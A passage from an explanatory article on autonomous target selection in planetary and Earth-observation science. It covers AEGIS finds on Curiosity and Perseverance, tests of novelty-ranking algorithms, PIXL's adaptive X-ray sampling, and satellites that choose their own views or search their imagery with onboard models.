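The spectra need more interpretation. ChemCam typically fires 30 shots at each point, and scientists drop the first five because they mostly measure dust, according to Gasda, Lanza and colleagues (2024), in *Manganese-Rich Sandstones as an Indicator of Ancient Oxic Lake Water Conditions*. Software converts the average of the rest into percentages of the common oxides, such as silica and iron oxide. It doesn't do this for chlorine or phosphorus, which both feature in the finds below, so someone has to look for their lines in the spectrum.

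ChemCam's French and American teams alternate weeks running the instrument. NASA's *Sol 1671* describes the usual Monday phone call in which one team tells the other what happened the week before. The same teams handle the results from targets AEGIS chose and from targets people chose.

### Fitting AEGIS into the plan

Curiosity's scientists began planning around AEGIS within a few sols of the start of routine use. NASA's *Sols 1346-1347* describes a two-sol plan from May 2016. On the first sol, ChemCam measured two targets that people had chosen, to track changes in silica around large fractures, and the rover then drove. For the second sol, the team had no pictures of the new location to aim with, so it used AEGIS to find a patch of bedrock.

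Results from AEGIS sometimes reach Earth in time to affect the next plan. Francis and Estlin report that Curiosity's team has often used such results to follow up on interesting chemistry. The team also uses AEGIS to save time. If there are three kinds of rock around the rover and AEGIS has already measured one, the team can spend a short planning session on the other two.

This is efficient, but it gives one AEGIS target more weight, because a few points on one slab have to represent a whole rock unit. The team can at least look at the close-up first and decide whether the slab is typical.

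Two papers by the developers report that AEGIS changed how scientists explore. *AEGIS autonomous targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* mentions an influence on their strategy, and *Incorporating AEGIS autonomous science into mars science laboratory rover mission operations* (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2018) describes changes to strategy and procedures. The example of the three rock types shows a modest change of this kind. People still decide what a site needs, but they start with one measurement already done.

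On Perseverance, the team includes AEGIS in most plans with a drive. Francis and colleagues say the team leaves it out when the rover has very little energy to spare or when another activity needs the time after the drive. Neither reason involves distrust of the software's choices.

### Sol 1612: a record for chlorine

On sol 1612, in February 2017, AEGIS picked a piece of bedrock on Curiosity's route up Mount Sharp. The fourth point ChemCam measured there had the strongest chlorine signal the instrument had recorded.

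That signal was hard to convert into a percentage because chlorine's emission lines are few and weak. Thomas, Ehlmann and colleagues (2019), in *Mars Science Laboratory Observations of Chloride Salts in Gale Crater, Mars*, first compared the spectrum with laboratory measurements. Their estimates ranged from 14.9% to 42.3% chlorine by weight, depending on the calibration. They considered values far above 20% unrealistic, partly because the common oxides already added up to 81% of the material.

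They then estimated the chlorine from the sodium. Across the rocks they studied, the two elements tended to rise together, which suggested halite (sodium chloride, or table salt). The point contained 14.7% sodium oxide, and ordinary bedrock in the area would account for 2.3 to 3.1%. That leaves about 12%. Each unit of sodium oxide, with a mass of 61.98, has two sodium atoms, and in halite each of those pairs with a chlorine atom of mass 35.45:

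12 × (2 × 35.45) / 61.98 = 13.7% chlorine

Thomas and colleagues calculated 13.8%, give or take 2.2, and settled on about 15% chlorine, or 25% halite.

JPL doesn't give the target profile for that sol, but the team generally wanted outcrop in this period, so the bedrock AEGIS chose was the kind of target they were after. AEGIS had no way to rank a salty slab above an ordinary one, and a geologist looking at the same image couldn't have done so either. Thomas and colleagues searched ChemCam's spectra from more than 19,000 points, up to sol 2127, and found 110 with high chlorine. Most often it was a single point in a raster about 3 centimetres across, with the same colour and texture as the bedrock around it.

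The number of measurements explains the find much better. High-chlorine points made up this share of the total:

110 / 19,000 = 0.58%, or about one in 173

At that rate, a nine-point grid would hit one about once in every 19 targets. AEGIS had chosen over 130 targets by March 2018, so it should have hit about seven. This assumes that the salt is spread evenly, which it isn't. Even so, the estimate makes a high reading on an AEGIS target unsurprising, though it was luck that the highest reading came from one.

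AEGIS's preference for outcrop did improve the odds of a record chlorine measurement. Soil along the route has about 1% chlorine almost everywhere, so a shot into soil was unlikely to produce a record. AEGIS hit outcrop about four times as often as the developers expected from blind pointing, which made each shot roughly four times as likely to produce one.

JPL reports that the find prompted a follow-up campaign but gives no details. Thomas and colleagues put such results to use by mapping the high readings, which were scattered through the mudstones and along the edges of veins rather than in the obvious salt layers that a drying lake might leave. They concluded that groundwater had later dissolved the salt and moved it. Their conclusion rests on the pattern of all 110 points and would hold without the record.

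### Sol 1662: phosphorus, manganese and iron

Fifty sols later, ChemCam found unusual amounts of phosphorus, manganese and iron on another target chosen by AEGIS. JPL reports in a single sentence that this find also prompted a follow-up campaign, but doesn't describe the rock, the settings or what people did next.

Dark features in the local bedrock may explain the enrichment. Gasda and colleagues describe them as lumps and layers that are typically rich in iron, magnesium and phosphorus, and occasionally in manganese. If the laser hit one of these, AEGIS had probably picked the slab for its size or brightness, and the raster happened to cross the dark feature. The selection criteria would then explain why AEGIS found bedrock, but not why it found the enrichment.

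A better-documented case came about three weeks afterwards, when the rover reached a band of sandstone with far more manganese than the surrounding rock. Ordinary bedrock in this formation averages 0.09% manganese oxide. Gasda and colleagues give these averages for the targets they studied from sols 1683 to 1690:

| Sol | Target | Chosen by | Manganese oxide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1683 | AEGIS post 1683a | AEGIS | 0.16% |
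| 1684 | AEGIS post 1684a | AEGIS | 0.14% |
| 1685 | AEGIS post 1685a | AEGIS | 1.68% |
| 1686 | Newport Ledge | People | 2.83% |
| 1689 | Denning Brook | People | 1.96% |
| 1690 | AEGIS post 1690a | AEGIS | 0.26% |

On sol 1685, AEGIS targeted a dark sandstone with nearly 19 times the usual manganese. The rover stayed where it was, and on the next sol the team aimed ChemCam at Newport Ledge, a similar rock nearby that had even more manganese. They also examined it with the X-ray spectrometer on the rover's arm, which AEGIS can't aim. The team seems to have been following up on the AEGIS result, but they might have chosen Newport Ledge from the pictures alone, since dark rocks stand out on pale ground.

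The less exciting AEGIS targets were also useful. Gasda and colleagues found manganese-rich sandstone only within a span of about 16 metres of elevation, and readings taken just before and after the rover crosses such a band help to show where it begins and ends. Nobody knew beforehand that the boundary was there, but AEGIS measured the rocks on both sides because the team ran it regularly after drives.

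### Sol 910: a stone made of silica

The selection criteria played a larger, though unusual, part in Perseverance's find. On sol 910 the rover had just left the top of Jezero crater's ancient delta and entered the Margin Unit, a rock deposit of uncertain origin. AEGIS picked a pale, shiny, pitted stone that was about 5 centimetres across and partly buried.

SuperCam measured ten points on the target. In *SuperCam detections of hydrated-silica in the Jezero crater* (2024), Beck, Dehouck and colleagues reported that nine of the points averaged 75% silica, while the tenth apparently fell on dust or a coating. The true figure was probably higher, because the measured oxides added up to only 83.5% and the calibration included few samples with so much silica.

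The infrared measurements showed that the silica contained water. Well-lit points absorbed light at 1.4, 1.9 and 2.2 micrometres. The 2.2-micrometre absorption can come from hydroxyl (an oxygen and a hydrogen atom) attached to either silicon or aluminium. Because laser measurements had shown less than 2% aluminium oxide, the scientists attributed the absorption to hydroxyl attached to silicon. The closest match was chalcedony, a very fine-grained form of silica.

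This identification was possible because people had added infrared measurements to AEGIS's runs seven months earlier. Without those measurements, the team would still have known that the stone was mostly silica, but it would have had little sign of water because the hydrogen signal from the laser was weak.

JPL doesn't give the settings for sol 910. If the team used its defaults, the software was set to target light-toned outcrop. The stone was light-toned but loose. The strictest count used on Curiosity treated only outcrop as a success, so it would have excluded this stone, even though it was one of the best finds on Perseverance.

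The software probably chose the sol 910 stone partly because it was bright. Silica is often pale, so choosing pale rocks is more likely to lead to a find like this than choosing dark ones. But brightness couldn't identify the stone's composition, because scientists had already measured several other pale loose rocks in the crater that seemed to be mixtures of silica and an aluminium-rich material. The sol 910 stone was unique among more than 500 SuperCam targets.

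In their 2024 report, Beck and colleagues said that Perseverance would look out for similar rocks, because silica preserves traces of microbes well. In *From hydrated silica to quartz* (2025), Beck, Beyssac and colleagues described five more, four chosen by people and one by AEGIS.

The best evidence came from a target that people chose, a rock called Emmons Glacier on the crater's rim. It was the only one of the six for which the team added Raman measurements, and these identified it as quartz beyond doubt. No one had found a rock made mainly of quartz on the Martian surface before. AEGIS's target at the same location is probably quartz too, but the scientists infer that from its neighbours because shadows made its infrared data unusable.

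AEGIS was no better than people at finding these rocks, as far as such small numbers can show. Beck, Beyssac and colleagues' conference summary, *From Hydrated Silica to Quartz*, gives SuperCam's total as over 950 targets. AEGIS had chosen 170 by September 2024, or about 18%. If its targets were as likely as people's to contain silica, AEGIS would have picked about one of the six stones. It picked two, but four of the six came from a single area. It's hard to say whether the 2024 plan to look for silica led to the later finds, since the rover had reached new ground by then.

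JPL's summary describes the sol 910 stone as the first detection of silica-rich material from an ancient hydrothermal system, where hot water moved through the rock. Beck and colleagues are more cautious, saying only that they prefer the hot-water explanation and that the evidence for it is strongest in the quartz. All six targets came from loose rocks, so nobody knows where they formed. A single system is the simplest explanation for the three types of silica, but Beck and colleagues write that several separate episodes are also very possible.

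### Leaving without a sample

AEGIS has also helped the Perseverance team decide to leave a place. Perseverance collects rock cores for a possible return to Earth, and each one takes time that the rover could use for driving. JPL reports that in one case, SuperCam data on targets AEGIS chose showed that the local rocks lacked the chemistry the team wanted, so the rover drove on without using a sampling cycle.

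JPL credits a paper from July 2023, so this must have happened within about 14 months of the team's first use of AEGIS. JPL's account doesn't include the site, the chemistry, the number of targets AEGIS measured, or what other evidence the team had.

Those details matter because showing that something is absent is harder than finding it. A raster covers a few centimetres. One or two rasters on typical slabs could be enough to show what the bulk of the bedrock is made of, but they could easily miss something as patchy as the salt on Curiosity's route. Pictures from the rover and maps from orbit would help the team judge whether the material it was looking for was widespread or patchy.

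The team would know if it had stayed and lost a few sols for nothing, but it may never find out if it leaves and the right rock was 10 metres away. So the case is good evidence that the team trusts AEGIS's measurements enough to act on them, but it can't show that leaving was correct.

Still, the software played a small part. AEGIS chose where to aim, SuperCam measured the chemistry, and people decided what the result meant for the route. If people had picked the target, they would have received the same kind of information a sol or more later.

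### How a result changes the next choice

Because AEGIS can't adjust its own profile, any correction after a disappointing measurement depends on people noticing the problem and having time to act.

The quickest response is for people to choose the next target themselves. NASA says one benefit of AEGIS on Perseverance is that early results can alert the team to an unusual composition while the rover is still close enough to take another look. The team can also change where the camera points, as it did after the Sun spoiled a source image.

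A new target profile would be the most direct correction, but in the Perseverance examples that Francis and colleagues give, the team never changed a profile because of a disappointing rock. In the published examples, people have mostly responded to results by changing their own actions rather than the software's selection criteria.

### What review can't recover

The laser has already fired by the time anyone sees the target. Firing at one uninteresting rock wastes little, but the waste could add up if a poor setting stayed in place for months. The pictures from each run give people a chance to notice the problem.

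The bigger problem is that the rover moves on. Rice explains in the Curiosity blog post *Sol 2849* that by the time scientists have analysed ChemCam's data on a rock, it is often "just a speck in the rearview mirror". A rock called Ayton was an exception because Curiosity had parked nearby for several weeks to drill. ChemCam measured small dark nodules in Ayton on sol 2837, and their chemistry was so different from the surroundings that the team measured the rock again 12 sols later. People had chosen Ayton, but the same problem affects AEGIS's targets even more, because the team runs AEGIS mostly while the rover is travelling.

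When a rover drives faster, scientists have less time to take a second look at what it passes. Perseverance has driven 347.7 metres in a day, about 50 times the range of the laser it uses for chemical measurements. Ken Farley, the mission's project scientist, says in JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA's Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* (2023) that something the team sees in the distance on one sol can be behind the rover on the next. The team could send the rover back for an exceptional rock, but would have to give up driving time.

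Scientists also can't determine the composition of rocks that AEGIS passed over and the rover never measured. A geologist can look at the source image and say that one of them looked more promising, but not what it was made of. The salt on sol 1612 looked like ordinary bedrock, so slabs that AEGIS ranked second could have held more of it. Scientists can therefore tell from the images that AEGIS picked soil or a loose stone, but not that it missed a discovery.

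Scientists can recheck the data the rover returned for years, including data from AEGIS targets that they first examined in a hurry. SuperCam's data are permanently public, so people outside the team that planned a measurement can check it too. Thomas and colleagues went back through more than five years of ChemCam spectra to look for chlorine. Gasda and colleagues used a newer calibration for manganese, which generally lowered the values reported earlier.

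If ASE deleted an image on board EO-1, scientists couldn't reanalyse it later with a better detector.

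## Experiments with other ways of choosing

AEGIS and ASE look for features that people have described in advance, so they could miss anything nobody thought to describe. A profile for large, pale outcrop gives a small, dark meteorite a low score, and a detector for hot ground won't respond to a landslide. Scientists have still made unexpected finds with AEGIS, such as the salt on sol 1612, but the surprise was the chemistry of the rocks, whose appearance matched the team's usual settings.

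Researchers have tried other methods, including ranking rocks by how unusual they look and having a language model search satellite images. Many of these experiments used archived pictures or simulations, but an X-ray instrument on Perseverance and a small satellite called CogniSAT-6 have made choices during actual missions, both within narrow limits.

### Matching, surprise and a fair sample

OASIS (the Onboard Autonomous Science Investigation System), the research system behind AEGIS, could choose targets by more than one kind of criterion. *Automated Targeting for the MER Rovers*, by Estlin, Castano and colleagues, describes software that could favour either the rock that best matched the scientists' description or the most novel rock. OASIS researchers also worked on representative sampling, in which the software groups rocks by appearance and picks examples from each group.

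These options can select different targets in the same picture. For example, if a picture showed 20 grey stones, three pale slabs and one shiny black lump, a profile for pale outcrop would pick a slab and a novelty ranking would pick the lump. Representative sampling would make sure that a grey stone was measured too. If every measurement went to slabs and oddities, scientists would learn little about what most of the ground is made of.

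OASIS also had the planner that the developers left out of the flight version of AEGIS. When OASIS found a good target, it sent the planner a "science alert". Before adding measurements, the planner checked that the rover could still finish its drive.

Arora, Furlong and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Modal Active Perception for Information Gathering in Science Missions*, criticise weighted scores for a different reason. Scientists usually want to answer a question, such as whether a place was once a riverbed, and the rock with the highest score may not help. Their software stores probabilities that link what a rover can measure to the possible answers. It then plans the route and picks the sensor that should most reduce uncertainty about the answer.

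Suppose a rover's software gives a riverbed and a desert equal odds, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Rounded pebbles turn up in 80% of riverbeds and 20% of deserts. Whether the rover finds pebbles or not, the odds become 80 to 20 one way or the other, and the remaining uncertainty is:

−(0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2) = 0.72 bits

Looking for pebbles therefore provides 0.28 bits of information. Looking for a large pale slab that is equally common in both places provides none, even if the slab would have ranked first by size and brightness.

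Arora and colleagues report that this approach beat simpler methods in simulations, and they also ran it on a test rover in a Mars-like yard. It gives the software more control over both criteria and actions, including where to drive and which sensor to use. But people still have to list the possible answers and supply the starting probabilities. The software can correct a wrong probability as data come in, but it cannot add an answer to the list.

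The second case, a NASA field project in the Mojave Desert, shows how incomplete that starting knowledge can be. A rover there measured neutrons to estimate how much water lay underground. Scientists discovered only at the end of the project that the readings were related to how the ground looked.

### Scoring how unusual a rock is

Novelty ranking is a smaller change, because it could fit into AEGIS without altering anything else. Wagstaff, Francis and colleagues tested it in *Novelty-Driven Onboard Targeting for Mars Rovers* (2020), using pictures that AEGIS had already used on Curiosity. They collected 6,005 of Rockster's outlines from sols 1343 to 2578. Francis, who also worked on AEGIS, reviewed the outlines up to sol 1703 and marked 108 that the science team might have found novel or interesting and hadn't seen on earlier sols. These included pale veins, dark material and plates of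 eroded rock.

The researchers then replayed the 28 sols that had at least one marked target. On each sol, most of the algorithms compared the new outlines with those from every earlier sol since 1343, as they would have had to on Mars. An algorithm earned a point for each marked target among its top two. The highest possible total was 54 rather than 56, presumably because two of the sols had only one marked target.

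The five algorithms define "unusual" differently:

- **PCA and DEMUD** build a compact model of earlier targets and measure how badly it reproduces the new one.
- **Isolation Forest** divides the targets at random, again and again. An unusual target ends up alone after only a few divisions.
- **RX** measures how far a target's features lie from the average of earlier targets.
- **Local RX** compares each pixel with the pixels around it, so it doesn't use earlier sols at all.

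RX is the easiest to work through by hand. If two features vary independently, its score is:

score = ((x₁ − μ₁) / σ₁)² + ((x₂ − μ₂) / σ₂)²

Each x is a feature of the new target, μ is the average for earlier targets, and σ is their standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary. In an invented case, earlier targets have an average brightness of 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and an average ruggedness of 20 with a standard deviation of 4. A pale slab has a brightness of 0.65 and a ruggedness of 22, and a dark patch has 0.30 and 24:

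Slab: (0.05 / 0.10)² + (2 / 4)² = 0.5

Dark patch: (−0.30 / 0.10)² + (4 / 4)² = 10

RX picks the dark patch, while a profile for pale outcrop would pick the slab. If the rover then spends several weeks among dark stones, so that the average brightness drops to 0.45 and the standard deviation grows to 0.20, the same dark patch scores only about 1.6.

With novelty ranking, the criteria change without anyone editing them. People choose the features and the algorithm, but what counts as unusual depends on where the rover has been. A team could still work out afterwards why the software made a choice, because the earlier pictures and outlines are also on Earth, but predicting the choice would be harder than with a fixed profile.

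### What the archive tests found

Wagstaff and colleagues tried three ways of describing each target: its raw pixels, seven statistics about their brightness, and nine of the features that AEGIS already calculates. The totals out of 54 were:

| Algorithm | Raw pixels | Seven statistics | Nine AEGIS features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation Forest | 27 | 23 | 34 |
| Local RX | 33 | not tested | not tested |
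| DEMUD | 32 | 29 | 26 |
| PCA | 32 | 25 | 31 |
| RX | not tested | 21 | 32 |

AEGIS's own ranking scored 23, and random choice averaged 14.5. As Wagstaff and colleagues conclude, every novelty algorithm beat AEGIS when the algorithm used its best description of the targets, but they identified that description from the same 28 sols. With the seven statistics, Isolation Forest only tied with AEGIS and RX did slightly worse. A team choosing a method for Mars would want to settle on a description before testing it on new sols.

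AEGIS was also at a disadvantage because it was looking for the kind of rock the team had specified. A low score here means only that it often chose something familiar, which could still have been a good choice.

All 28 sols contained something novel, so the test couldn't show what happens on a sol with nothing novel. A ranking always puts some target first, even among identical stones. Wagstaff and colleagues suggest a threshold, so that a novel target would replace the usual choice only if it scored high enough. They also suggest measuring one target of each kind after a drive. Neither change would give the software a new kind of action, and a bad pick would waste one laser measurement.

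In 2021, Kerner, Wagstaff and colleagues followed this up in *Novelty-Driven Onboard Target Selection in Grayscale and Color Mars Rover Images* with two scenes that AEGIS hadn't analysed on Mars. One was Garden City, where prominent veins run through the bedrock. They ran the novelty algorithms and a standard AEGIS profile on a grey navigation picture from sol 930 and a colour picture from sol 939. The only method they say missed the veins was Isolation Forest, which had won the earlier test. The standard profile therefore seems to have found them too, which makes sense if it favoured bright targets, so Garden City is a poor example of something that only a novelty ranking could find.

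The other scene contained two large, dark meteorites named Lebanon and Littleton. Every method picked a meteorite in the colour picture, but none did in the grey picture from three sols earlier, where even people have trouble seeing them. This was at least partly because Rockster hadn't outlined the meteorites, so they weren't among the candidates and no change to the ranking could have helped. Colour could give any ranking more candidates, including the one AEGIS uses now, although two scenes are too few to say how often it would.

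### When the unusual thing is a shadow

Novelty algorithms cannot distinguish a scientific surprise from a meaningless one. A wheel track or a deep shadow can differ from earlier rocks as much as a meteorite does, and OASIS's rock finder had already misidentified tracks and shadows as rocks. If a rock finder outlines one of these, a novelty ranking may put it first because it is so unlike a rock.

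The archive tests produced similar mistakes. On sol 1400, some algorithms preferred outlines that merged several rocks into one, probably because the merged shapes had odd measurements. On sol 1685, some picked a plate of eroded rock that was truly novel but distant and partly covered in sand, so the laser would probably have hit the sand. In both of Kerner and colleagues' scenes, some of the picks in the grey pictures were parts of the rover.

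AEGIS's existing checks would remove some of these. They exclude the rover's hardware, for example, and a distance limit could exclude a plate that was too far away. Shadows and merged rocks are harder to filter out, because they can have a sensible size and position.

Neither a profile based on appearance nor a search for novel appearance could have singled out the salt on sol 1612, because it looked like ordinary bedrock. The software can choose targets by composition only after measuring it.

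### PIXL: choosing by chemistry

PIXL, the Planetary Instrument for X-ray Lithochemistry, does this on a very small scale. It sits at the end of Perseverance's arm and scans a patch of rock point by point, usually overnight. It directs X-rays at each point and measures the X-rays that the elements there give off in response. A common scan covers 5 by 7 millimetres in 2,337 points and takes about 10 hours. PIXL normally spends 10 seconds on each point.

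Longer measurements are more precise, but there isn't time to do one at every point, and nobody knows beforehand where the rare minerals are. Lawson, Kizovski and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling with PIXL on the Mars Perseverance Rover*, describe how the software decides where to spend extra time. After each point, it condenses the spectrum into 22 numbers, most of them for the signal from one element. It compares these with up to 32 rules written on Earth. If a rule matches, PIXL stays at the point for another 30 seconds. Because precision improves with the square root of the time, 40 seconds instead of 10 doubles the ratio of signal to noise:

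√(40 / 10) = 2

Most of the rules have this form:

(w · p) / (|w| |p|) > β

Here p is the list of 22 readings and w is a list of weights. The dot means multiplying each reading by its weight and adding the results. Dividing by the vector lengths of p and w makes the rule respond to the proportions of the elements, not the overall strength of the signal. For the rules the team derived by machine learning, the cut-off β is 0, so a point qualifies if the weighted sum is positive.

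In the chromium rule, for example, chromium has a weight of 0.868, aluminium −0.208 and potassium −0.204. Ignoring the other elements, invented readings of 2, 5 and 2 would give:

0.868 × 2 − 0.208 × 5 − 0.204 × 2 = 0.29

PIXL would stay longer. With a chromium reading of 1, the sum would be −0.58 and PIXL would move on.

Scientists choose which compounds matter and how much of each should count. For this set of rules, a standard learning program calculated the weights from scans made on sols 125 to 751. The team can run rules on old scans before sending them to Mars, using a copy of the flight software that reproduces PIXL's behaviour exactly.

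PIXL's software can change very little about the scan. People choose the rock, the grid of points and the number of long measurements, typically 45. The long measurements add 22.5 minutes to a 10-hour scan, which is only enough time for about 6% more ordinary points. Every point still gets its 10 seconds, so a wrong choice loses no data that an ordinary scan would have returned. Of the four parts of a choice, PIXL widens the criteria to include chemistry, leaves the candidates fixed, and adds only one action, a longer measurement.

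Lawson and colleagues tested the rules on more than 13,300 points from sols 847 to 921, all measured after the training scans. Their counts allow two different questions:

| Rule | Share of wanted points it found | Share of its long measurements on wanted points |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium oxide | 126 of 128 (98%) | 126 of 145 (87%) |
| Phosphorus oxide | 54 of 58 (93%) | 54 of 76 (71%) |
| Titanium oxide | 25 of 29 (86%) | 25 of 56 (45%) |
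| Carbonate | 68 of 556 (12%) | 68 of 153 (44%) |

According to the paper, fewer than 0.7% of unwanted points triggered any one rule, but there were more than 12,000 such points, so even a tiny share could use up a budget of 45. More than half of the titanium rule's long measurements went to points below the team's limit, though some of these may still have been useful. The carbonate rule did worst, partly because PIXL can't detect carbon directly. Its misses mattered little because these rocks contained so much carbonate that longer measurements didn't change the results.

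Two further rules respond to any large jump in the copper or zirconium reading rather than to a particular mixture, which makes them a little like a novelty detector. Lawson and colleagues describe 21 long measurements that the copper rule triggered, only four of which were on rock that was actually rich in copper. Most of the others came from false peaks caused by diffraction, in which crystals in the rock bounce PIXL's own X-rays into the detector.

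The zirconium rule never triggered on Mars. According to the simulation, three points in a rock called Dragon's Egg would have qualified on sol 865, but by then PIXL had used all 45 long measurements, mostly on phosphorus and chromium, and was only about halfway through the scan. The software takes matches in the order it finds them and doesn't reserve time for rarer ones. Giving each rule its own allowance of long measurements would be one way to fix this.

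The extra time mostly made existing results more reliable. Longer measurements corrected the phosphorus oxide figure for Dragon's Egg from 10.4% to 7.9% and removed false signs of zinc and yttrium in another rock. They didn't reveal any new trace elements in the minerals the team had targeted. The team had specified in advance what PIXL should look for, so its learned rules are open to the same basic objection as AEGIS's profile, although they can recognise things that a camera can't.

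### Looking ahead from orbit

After a cloudy picture, ASE usually had to wait for a later orbit to try again. Dynamic Targeting, a newer JPL project, tries to choose a better view during the same pass. *Flight of Dynamic Targeting on the CogniSAT-6 Spacecraft* (Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2025) lists what this requires: a sensor that can look ahead, a fast onboard computer, and an instrument to take the follow-up image.

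CogniSAT-6 is a briefcase-sized satellite from the companies Ubotica and Open Cosmos. It has only one camera, so it has to tilt forward 40 to 50 degrees, take a picture, and tilt back before it passes over the same ground. JPL's *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* (2025) gives the distance ahead as about 500 kilometres and the satellite's speed as 7.5 kilometres per second. The time available is roughly:

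500 / 7.5 = 67 seconds

The time ranges from 60 to 90 seconds, depending on the angle. A neural network, trained on Earth to recognise clouds, marks the cloudy pixels in the picture. The software averages the cloud cover along the direction of travel to get one number for each position from left to right, then looks for the strip with the least cloud.

Suppose six neighbouring positions are 90%, 80%, 30%, 10%, 20% and 70% cloudy, and the camera's view is two positions wide. The totals for each pair are 170, 110, 40, 30 and 90, so the software picks the fourth and fifth positions. It looks up the matching sideways tilt in a table that people calculated beforehand. The analysis has to finish within 6 seconds.

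That table also corrects for the Earth's rotation. At the equator the ground moves east at about 465 metres per second, so in 90 seconds it can shift by:

465 × 90 = 41,850 m, or about 42 km

Without the correction, the satellite could choose a clear strip and then photograph the clouds beside it.

The first test took place in mid-July 2025, and the team had flown eight by the end of August. According to a JPL slide presentation (2025), the whole demonstration ran from July through September. The team discovered only in flight that the camera's colour bands didn't line up at such a steep forward angle. This disrupted the original cloud detector, so the team switched to a version that used a single black-and-white image.

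JPL calls this the first time a satellite has looked ahead, analysed the picture with onboard AI and decided where to point, though the basic idea was already in use. Before the flight, Steve Chien told Aerospace America that Japan's GOSAT-2 was the only satellite publicly known to look ahead and retarget. The magazine reported that the CogniSAT-6 trials would involve looking for volcanoes and wildfires, but the first flights had an easier task, and JPL listed searches for storms and hot spots as later tests.

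CogniSAT-6 can choose from more candidates than ASE could, because it can pick any strip within the look-ahead picture, including places nobody has requested. People still set the criterion, which is simple. The spacecraft can either make a sideways tilt from the table or, in JPL's description, skip the image if the scene is too cloudy. During tests, people can compare the look-ahead picture with the final image. Once a mission uses the software routinely, they would have less to check when an image is skipped.

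The flights showed that the satellite could complete the sequence in time. To measure how much the sequence improved the images, the team would need to compare the amount of cloud in them with the amount directly below the satellite on the same passes. JPL's article doesn't include this comparison.

### Learned models, in orbit and on the ground

Reports of "AI satellites" often mix up analysing an image with choosing what to observe. Wang and colleagues separate these in their review: for a system to make a scientific decision, what it measures has to change what it does next. Recent work looks rather different when sorted this way:

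| Work | Where it ran | What the software chose |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud avoidance on CogniSAT-6, 2025 | In orbit | Where to point during the pass |
| Plain-language searches on YAM-9, 2026 | In orbit | Which areas to flag |
| General model for satellite images, 2025 | In orbit, on uploaded images | No targets |
| Aiming at volcanic plumes, 2025 | Study on the ground | Where to aim within a plume |
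| Learned observation planners, 2025 | Simulation | Which places to sample |
| Planning with weather-satellite data, 2026 | Test problems on the ground | Which places to sample |

*The Next Era for Earth Observation Spacecraft* (Rijlaarsdam, Hendrix and colleagues, 2025) traces neural networks in orbit back to the German satellite BIRD, launched in 2001 with a "neuro-chip" for processing images. In a 2002 experiment, BIRD's onboard processing separated water from land and found a hot spot. Many later satellites have used neural networks to detect clouds, floods or ships in pictures they had already taken.

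The biggest recent change is that people can state the criteria in words. In April 2026, the satellite YAM-9 ran Gemma 3, a Google DeepMind model that handles text and images. Gadget Review's *A Satellite Just Learned to Search Its Own Imagery in Real Time* reports that JPL software turned written requests into tasks for the model. One request was to identify infrastructure around railway hubs, and another was to find places "where natural environment meets human development". With ASE, scientists had to turn a question like that into thresholds for particular wavelengths.

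YAM-9 made the first reported use of such a model in orbit, but ASE had been detecting lava and ice on board since 2004. Human Progress' *A Satellite Just Learned to Find Things on Its Own* and *In a First For Science, A Satellite Has Identified What It's Seeing* (Nield, 2026) both present the satellite's detection as a first. The Human Progress article quotes a report that the satellite found what it was looking for without human analysts, though people wrote its requests. Gadget Review describes the model as classifying images and flagging areas, not re-aiming the camera.

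A written request is much easier to change than a detector, but less exact. A threshold gives the same result every time, and anyone can check the arithmetic. A request for places where nature meets human development leaves open whether a farm counts, and the model may classify it differently than the scientist would. Gadget Review adds that the satellite sent back only the filtered results, so, as with ASE's summaries, people couldn't search them for anything the software had missed.

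*First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model* (2025) reports running a general model for satellite images on a computer in orbit. A power fault had disabled the camera, so the team uploaded existing pictures and commanded the analysis from the ground. The model's outputs matched those on Earth, which is useful to know before a mission relies on such a model, but the test did not involve aiming a camera.

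Software that learns to plan observations, rather than only to recognise things, still runs mostly on the ground. *Learning-Based Planning for Improving Science Return of Earth Observation Satellites* (2025) compares learned planners with "greedy" rules, which take the most valuable target available at each moment. A greedy rule can waste limited energy. For example, a satellite with power for one more measurement may use it on an ordinary cloud just before a rare storm comes into view. A planner with data for the whole path would save the power for the storm, but a real satellite has only the data its sensors have collected so far.

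Another way to reduce this problem is to look further ahead. *Dynamic Targeting of Satellite Observations Using Supplemental Geostationary Satellite Data* (2026) gives the planner weather satellite data covering up to the next 35 minutes of the orbit, compared with about a minute from CogniSAT-6's own camera. It compares planners on four test problems. Ubotica has also continued to work on onboard planning, and SatNews' *Ubotica Demonstrates Autonomous Onboard Satellite Scheduling for Maritime Surveillance* (2026) announced a demonstration in November 2026.

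Better planning helps only if the instrument can move quickly enough to follow the plan. *Real-Time Instrument Planning and Perception for Novel Measurements of Dynamic Phenomena* (2025) reports large gains from aiming at the most useful parts of volcanic plumes, if the software recognises the plume well. It also notes that very agile sensors are rare, so many spacecraft couldn't use the method.
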